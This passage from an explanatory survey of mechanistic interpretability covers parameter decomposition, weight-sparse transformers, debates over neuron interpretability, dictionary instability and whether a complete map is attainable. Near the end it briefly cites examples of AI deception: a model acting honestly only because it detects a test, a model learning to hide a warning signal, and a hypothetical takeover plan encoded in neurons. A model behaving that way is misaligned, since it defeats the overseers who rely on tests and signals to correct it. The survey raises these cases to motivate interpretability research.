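Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction on its own, and found six. They form two routes. In one, attention carries information about female words from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rises to 90%. The same six also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

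This would be an excellent result by the usual standards of circuit research, but the probability of "her" fell below 0.05% when an adversary chose which of the other components to keep. The six components can produce the answer, but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other answers.

The researchers then repeated the search with an adversary present and obtained a graph of 150 components. Even this graph is incomplete, because adversarial ablation still lowers the probability to 44%. They followed its two main routes and did not try to understand the rest.

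Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that most methods for finding circuits have the same weakness, because they don't use an adversary when they remove parts of a network. This objection is serious if a circuit is supposed to be the model's whole computation of an answer, but less so if the question is only where the preference for "her" over "his" comes from. When the researchers removed the last component of the first route from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his", as the six-component account implies.

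### Rewriting one component by hand

If a component is a real mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with one that strongly raises the score of the letter "o":

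W′ = W + (u_new − u)vᵀ

The model then predicted a surprised face for emoticons in general. The edit was rank-one, like the edits to facts in GPT, but its reading direction came from the decomposition.

The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated components. As with the edits to facts, the manual edit's success alone is weak evidence about where the model stores the behaviour, but its small effect on unrelated text suggests that the reading direction picks out emoticons.

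A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned components of the same model. Its results improved when the author trained just the one component whose description mentioned only German.

### What the components leave unexplained

Identifying the components does not fully explain the model's computation. The graphs for "her" show how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. To do that, researchers would have to describe how a neuron's nonlinear function combines inputs from several components, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. They also lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is, so they rely on low rank and infrequent use as substitutes.

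The method depends on different inputs needing different parts of the network. In *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant expected VPD to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. For example, if every input to the two-by-two matrix were a mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the layer would always need both A and B, so the minimality loss would not favor them over C and D.

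VPD also takes a lot of compute relative to the model it explains. Based on its published dimensions, the causal-importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model, but each training step runs the model several times for the adversary.

A model with a trillion parameters would be about 15,000 times larger than this one. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method to need changes for larger models, including a better adversary and a better causal-importance network. As of October 2026, no one seems to have decomposed a larger complete language model. VPD's results therefore come from a model that can close brackets and choose pronouns but has few of the abilities that people want a map to explain.

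### Training networks that are easier to map

Researchers can also try to keep mechanisms separate during training, rather than splitting the weights afterward. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights must be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, so there are fewer connections that a circuit could include.

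For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each network as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted text about as well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But these tests did not use an adversary, so a circuit that passes them could still be incomplete in the way the six components for "her" were.

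Sparse weights make a network less capable for its size. Larger models reduce this disadvantage, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Models of that size are far too small to replace the ones people use.

They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained linear maps, called bridges, between the two models' activations at each layer, so that a run could switch between dense and sparse layers and still predict text well. A researcher could then study a computation in the sparse model and use the bridges to look for it in the dense one. But the mixed model could predict text well even if the two models compute in different ways.

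In July 2026, another group tested how far one can interpret such networks weight by weight. A language model examined the inputs on which removing a weight changed the network's predictions, then wrote one short description of when that weight matters. The researchers counted the weight as interpretable only if the description also held for new text. They examined two sparse and two dense transformers, and more weights passed in the sparse ones. In a sparse model, 12% to 31% of weights passed.

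This measures coverage directly as a share of weights, and at least 69% of them have no such description. Some of these weights may serve several purposes. For others, the rest of the network may compensate when only one weight is missing. Even a successful description covers only the circumstances in which a weight matters, and researchers would still have to work out what it contributes to the computation.

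## The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers use sparse dictionaries and parameter components to replace a network's neurons with new units, because most neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this replacement is usually unnecessary. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks have one understandable job.

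Neurons are a good place to start because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so rotating their summed inputs can change the result. The residual stream's coordinates have no special meaning, since one can rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour. For two neurons with summed inputs of 1 and −1, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Training can therefore give individual neurons a role that it can't give individual coordinates of the stream, though it need not give each neuron a single meaning.

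### A second look at the car circuit

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that these things have no known feature in common. Cammarata re-examined the same images and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it.

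These extra cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any set of objects. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then links them by noting that Italy produces them all. A link like this is little use unless it predicts new cases. "V shape" does predict flames and foxes, though it is less obvious how cat legs fit.

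Cammarata also rejects the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, a circuit in which a car detector had strong connections to neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for later use. To use it, a later neuron would need weights that combine the dog neurons in the right proportions to recover "car", and Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". In a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. If some of the supposed dog neurons are pose neurons, a car could activate them by being in one of those poses.

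Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind, so the original example is weak evidence. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to early layers of the same network and split some polysemantic neurons into latents with clearer meanings. Some features of InceptionV1 may therefore be spread across several neurons. This result does not establish superposition, because dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, as Barez and colleagues note.

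### Neurons that grow into related meanings

Cammarata thinks InceptionV1's late layers are hard to interpret mainly because of its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret.

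Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than more arbitrary mixtures. This directly tests the superposition explanation, which predicts more arbitrary mixtures in smaller networks because networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons. However, he judged the neurons informally. If a small network with a single car neuron can still distinguish a convertible from a minivan, it must use a combination of neurons to do so.

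Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining polysemantic neurons result from recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to two unrelated things, the letters "pr" and scrambled web addresses, but the addresses encoded words containing "pr".

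Recursive generalization differs from superposition in what it predicts about training. If a network combines concepts only because they rarely occur together, it could pair almost any two of them. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should visibly develop from an earlier one. Cammarata reports this pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the least interpretable neurons of an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture.

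But two meanings with a shared history are still different. Someone using a map has to know whether the neuron is responding to "iy" or to "do it yourself" on a given input, and may need to look at other neurons to tell.

### Why estimates range from 1.7% to 90%

Early studies found few readable neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0. In the same year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 explanations captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activations. Another early study found more readable neurons with an easier test, whether a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about a neuron. *Anthropic's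 SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that 35% of neurons passed, or 60% after a change to the model's activation function, though the change may have hidden other features.

| Model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| Anthropic's standard model | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
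| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% of a sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | About 90% of poles |

The third row, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, covers the same model as the first but uses a different test. For example, a neuron might have a value of 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same concept, and random values between −1 and 1 on all other tokens. This neuron fails the 2023 test because even a perfect description of its strong activations explains only 23% of the variance, but it passes the 2026 test because it has one main meaning. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

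The estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counts poles because a neuron in a modern language model can give strong outputs of either sign. Its output is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the input to the MLP and g and u are two reading directions. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the dot products are 4 and 3, the output is about 11.8. If they are 4 and −3, it is about −11.8. The positive and negative outputs can respond to different things, so each counts as a pole.

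In this preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that about 7% of poles have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He sets no single cutoff for weak activations and warns that the figures depend on the cutoff, the layer and what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

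The cutoff can greatly change how many tokens are counted. If a neuron's highest value is 10, a rule that counts everything above half the maximum might cover 0.1% of tokens, while a rule that counts the top 3% might include values as low as 1 and cover thirty times as many. How a meaning is defined matters too. *NeuronScope* (2026) split individual neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into several clusters of meaning, such as causation and the use of prepositions.

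### Testing descriptions against a language model

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLPs into many small networks and uses only a few of them on each token.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these small networks on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This means that on a typical input the model depends mostly on a small number of strong activations. For each neuron, these are mainly values in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range. The neurons that remain differ from one input to the next, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of neurons are useless.

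A 2.9% increase in loss is not negligible. It would raise the loss of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed to about 2.79, a level the model reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through training. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where both dot products are negative. These outputs are usually small; for dot products of −4 and −3, the formula gives only 0.2. So some weak activations may matter more than the average loss suggests.

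The researchers described what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They did this for many inputs and grouped the inputs on which the neuron interacts with similar parts of the network. Each group is a mode. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

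A clustering method can find a few groups in almost any data, so it is important to know whether arbitrary directions would also appear to have few modes. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines but state their headline results without comparing them to these baselines. Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionaries scored high, which shows why such controls matter.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

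- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts. This is a fairly easy comparison, because a description that said "ships" instead of "the Titanic" would still exclude most random texts.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions repaired. They recovered 73% of the damage that was restorable. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of this was restorable, the predictions would recover about 0.006.
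- **Writing.** The judge used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most relevant to a complete map because it measures whether a description can replace part of the computation. But the reported score is for removing only one neuron. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors could add up, as transcoders' errors did when they received one another's outputs.

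### Evidence from transcoders

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output of each reduced MLP. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Without the correction, both measures were worse.

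Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. These copies were a small share of most dictionaries but accounted for over half of latent activity in late layers. They then compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the copies alone scored the same, and the other latents together scored 0.05.

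Latents also copy neurons in computations with a known geometry. Among the transcoder latents for Llama's addition, only those that matched the neurons found by Feucht and colleagues had strong effects. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma, seven of eight latents for the position in a line followed the activity of a single neuron. Neurons and curves may therefore be two ways to describe the same computation, with each neuron covering part of the curve.

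However, the copies do not capture everything. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as separate features. Gemma used three neurons for the word "red", each of which also had other meanings. Latents that combined two to four neurons were easier to interpret.

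They also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when it sampled the whole range.

### From described neurons to explained behaviour

Even a perfect description of every MLP neuron would leave out attention and how the neurons' outputs add up in the residual stream. For example, a list of the neurons that respond to each character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would not show how attention heads compare the count with the line width.

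Combinations of neurons are another difficulty. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that language models represent concepts by adding together groups of neurons, and that the same neurons contribute to several concepts. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correct descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal the plan.

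Cammarata expects the work to become easier as it proceeds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls it "highly speculative" that this will be most of what researchers need. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, Olah describes getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model as a separate challenge.

### How researchers responded

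Some of the early praise was extravagant. thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that the day the essay was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people might remember the publication as "a major moment in scientific history". Evžen Wybitul observed that much of the enthusiasm came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field considered the essay merely fine.

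Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples were still polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the idea little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the internals of leading models.

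Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily conflict, because someone can know what activates a neuron without knowing how the network uses it to produce an answer. These reactions came before the companion study, whose tests address part of the complaint about loose definitions. A description that predicts new activations has some content, even if its wording is broad. The study does not address Nanda's objection about combinations.

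### What remains of superposition

Cammarata's evidence mainly concerns whether polysemantic neurons show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. It does not affect the proofs about how many features a layer can store or compute, or the experiments in which small networks learned to use superposition. In the network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, for instance, only combinations of neurons identified a feature.

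Compression can also make neurons share functions in a network trained on language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) took a layer with 8,192 neurons, few of them active at once, and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The smaller MLP reproduced the layer's outputs with a normalized squared error of 7.8%, although it had too few neurons to match each original neuron with a separate one. This accuracy alone does not show whether neurons share a meaning arbitrarily or because the original neurons were related. The smaller MLP was also trained only to imitate the layer, so a network trained on text might be organized differently.

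The residual stream would have superposition even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the MLPs have neurons, so most neurons' writing directions would have to overlap with others. A later component that reads one neuron's output from the stream could then pick up interference from other neurons, so a map made of single-meaning neurons would also need to show how the network keeps their signals apart.

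## Whether a network has one correct map

A network can be described in terms of latents, curves, parameter components or neurons, and more than one of these descriptions can fit it well. A good fit therefore does not show that one description is correct and the others are wrong. The same problem affects even the angles between activations, which can change without changing the network's output.

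### Angles that the output does not determine

Suppose that one linear map produces activations h and another, W, reads them. One can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix D and compensate in the next weights:

h′ = Dh

W′ = WD⁻¹

Since W′h′ = Wh, the output stays the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) calls this gauge freedom, a physics term for changes in a description that don't affect anything measurable.

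For example, two inputs might produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the next layer takes their dot products with the weights (1, 1), it gets 2 and 0. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only about 37 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. But if the weights change to (1/3, 1), the next layer still gets 2 and 0.

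The same stretch would turn a circle of months into an ellipse. The months would still lie in a plane and keep the same order around a closed loop, so these properties are safer to rely on than exact angles or distances.

Cain inserted such matrices before the last layer of two trained image classifiers. The classifiers' predictions did not change, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

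Few parts of a language model have this much freedom. The inside of an attention head has it because no nonlinearity separates the matrix that transforms the information from the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. One can only reorder ReLU neurons or rescale each by a positive number, for instance by doubling its input weights and offset and halving its output weights.

Normalization removes most of the freedom in the residual stream because it divides the activations by their length before each component reads them. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1 and give a reading of 1. The stretch turns them into (3, 0) and (0, 1). After division by their lengths, the new readings are 1/3 and 1, so the output has changed. The stream can still be rotated, but rotation leaves the angles unchanged.

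Angles in the residual stream are therefore well defined, but later components may not preserve them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the attention heads that compare character counts with line widths first change the angles between the two sets of representations.

### Right angles between random concepts

Cain recommends that researchers either use quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates or state their choice. A common choice is whitening, which transforms the activations to vary equally in all directions but can itself create patterns.

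In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued that language models represent hierarchies of concepts through right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal". They also argued that the members of a category, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They derived these patterns from a formal definition of a concept and tested them on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

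*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the same patterns for random concepts and even for concepts with opposite meanings. The researchers explain that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost all vectors in it nearly perpendicular to each other. The polytopes are also unsurprising, because any four points that do not lie in the same plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

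A simplified example shows how the right angles in a hierarchy can arise from nesting alone. Suppose that four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, that "animal" is the average of all four, and that "bird" is the average of the first two:

animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

bird = (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)

bird − animal = (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4)

The dot product of the first and third vectors is zero. This would be true of any four words with perpendicular vectors and any two chosen from them, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate method than averaging, but the example shows why random groups of words are a necessary control.

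The critique shows that we cannot use these right angles and polytopes to tell whether a language model represents a hierarchy of concepts. The model may still represent one.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse dictionaries also raise the question of uniqueness, because researchers have to choose how many latents to use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They compared eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small.

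To test completeness, researchers added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the latents that lacked a close match reduced the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. Adding latents that had a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

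Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to represent a blue square, while one with nine can give each combination of colour and shape its own latent and so needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours these combined latents, much as it favours absorption.

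They then trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary from 2,304 new ones. It used about four new directions for each latent and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

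Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so chance alone cannot account for the 55%. But a latent that decomposes this way could still match a real feature. If a network places related features close together, as in the toy model that arranged months in a circle, its own Einstein feature would overlap with its features for scientists and Germany. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing the dictionary size that best suits each task.

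### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They used the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights varied. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if any latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

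About half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. Another 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens did not reduce the unstable share below about 8%.

Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling patterns, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

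As a control, the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, but their descriptions could still predict when they would be active. Testing for reproducibility therefore detects a failure that testing descriptions can miss.

Dictionaries can contain different directions that span the same subspace. Any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can be combined to rebuild every point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 shared a plane. Latents for the 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, compared with only about a quarter of the time for the 20 in the plane.

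Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could produce the same kind of disagreement, but nobody has shown that the unstable latents for word beginnings belong to a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that shared subspaces may not cause every unstable latent.

Large subspaces overlap by chance, so agreement about subspaces also needs a baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides one for a particular cluster of latents in each model by comparing dictionaries with different random starts. On its scale, 1 means complete overlap.

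| Model | Measured overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The agreement was barely above chance in GPT-2 but far above it in the larger models. However, the contributions of the latents in these clusters partly or almost entirely cancelled out, so a reproducible subspace may be an artifact of dictionary training.

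The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the method. With a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, although these dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well. Leask and colleagues, who also used a penalty, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. By contrast, *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents.

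A method can give the same result on every run and still be wrong. If its training objective rewards latents for combinations such as "blue square", every run may produce such latents, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

### Two readings of the same neurons

Researchers who agree on the units can still disagree about the algorithm. XOR equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network can compute it with two neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). It outputs 1 when the first neuron's value minus twice the second's is positive.

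| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row of the table. In one, the first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the network outputs "OR but not AND". In the other, the first neuron already computes XOR, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no.

An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we copy the first neuron's value of 2 from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where only one input is 1. On the first reading, OR is still true and the answer should stay 1, but on the second, XOR is now false and the answer should become 0. The network computes 2 − 0 = 2 and answers 1, which rules out the second reading. The first reading is consistent with the results of all swaps of this kind.

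But more than one algorithm can pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first listed every circuit, or part of the network, that could compute XOR by itself, then looked for logical operations that matched its neurons. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

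They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms passed the swap tests perfectly, each in several places in the network.

Several circuits found in the same network don't necessarily contradict each other. If a network has a spare copy of a mechanism, one complete map can include both copies. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile because they imply different intermediate variables. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to show that an explanation is wrong. A more complex task would allow more tests, but it would also have more candidate algorithms.

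### Alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers can still run the swap tests with an alignment map, which converts activations into values of the algorithm's variables and back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the result depends on which maps are allowed. The swaps worked almost perfectly with sufficiently complex nonlinear maps, even in networks that could not do the task. With linear maps, they came close to that only in the fully trained network.

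A complex map can succeed in this way by doing the computation itself. It can recover the network's input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable, and output new activations that the later layers turn into the required answer. Almost any algorithm could then appear to match the network.

### Narrowing the choice

One solution is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable because the next layer also starts with linear operations, so the network could easily use a variable that a linear map can isolate. But as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out, methods that use linear maps rely on the linear representation hypothesis. For example, a linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, but it cannot separate the angle from the distance to the centre if the network uses them as two variables.

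Another solution is to test each map on interventions that weren't used to find it. Moving Llama's sums between calendar and addition problems was one such test, and the adversarial ablations of the six components for "her" were another. These tests can eliminate wrong maps, but a rival map that nobody has thought of might also pass them.

A third response is to accept several maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to support prediction or control. It also notes that many philosophers of science accept several explanations of one phenomenon if they serve different purposes. For example, Haiku's line-break mechanism can be described as latents or as curves.

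This response is most convincing when someone can translate one map into the other without consulting the network. The maps then differ only in notation, like activations before and after a change of coordinates. The response is less convincing when the maps lead to different predictions or when each leaves out something important. For instance, someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to know about every circuit that can produce it, because disabling one may leave another intact.

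## The arguments over whether a complete map is attainable

Researchers who disagree about whether a complete map is attainable mostly accept the same experimental results. They differ on whether the failures so far come from immature methods or from the nature of large networks, and on why anyone would need a complete map.

### The case for trying

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He says that behaviour is often not enough to determine what a model is doing, since an honest model and a model that acts honestly only because it has detected a test can give the same answers. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions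 at once.

He also expects future systems to be very different from current ones. Developers can better predict whether a safety method will work on a new system if they know why it works. Otherwise, it may fail without warning.

These premises explain why full understanding would be valuable. Gao argues that it is also worth attempting because researchers can measure progress towards it, even without an agreed definition. They can replace activations with values predicted from written explanations, or remove everything outside a circuit, and check how much the model's performance drops. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty left to improve, but the scores would also be zero if the strict standard were unreachable.

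Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads that had over 1,500 channels in total. Their explanation left out the MLPs. The weight-sparse networks perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained those networks to be easy to interpret, so the smaller circuits partly reflect that training rather than better methods. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. He concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but defends the research as a risky project with a large potential benefit.

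A commenter on Gao's essay gave another reason to make the bet. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal while the problem remains. Developers who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly.

### Whether researchers have the right concepts

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey applies Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, in which a paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm until the unsolved ones cause a crisis, which a new paradigm may resolve. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm, including distributed representations, sparse coding and ablation, from computational neuroscience.

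Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first studied individual neurons and ran into problems when many turned out to be polysemantic. The second, from 2022, relied on sparse dictionaries, and he thinks it entered a crisis in 2025. Its unsolved problems include feature splitting and feature absorption, and it has no satisfactory definition of a feature and no explanation for the geometry of features.

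He suggests that parameter decomposition, which his own team works on, might start a third wave. This approach treats mechanisms as more basic than features, and explains the geometry of features by the mechanisms the network has to apply to them. The components must add up to the original weights, so the account cannot leave out any mechanism.

That guarantee does not make a decomposition useful, because the unmodified weights also contain every mechanism and a decomposition can still divide them in an unhelpful way. In the later VPD experiments, certain combinations of components that the method had rated as unimportant could still change the output. Having a paradigm also does not show that a field can reach its goal. Sharkey himself remarks that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress with the same paradigm.

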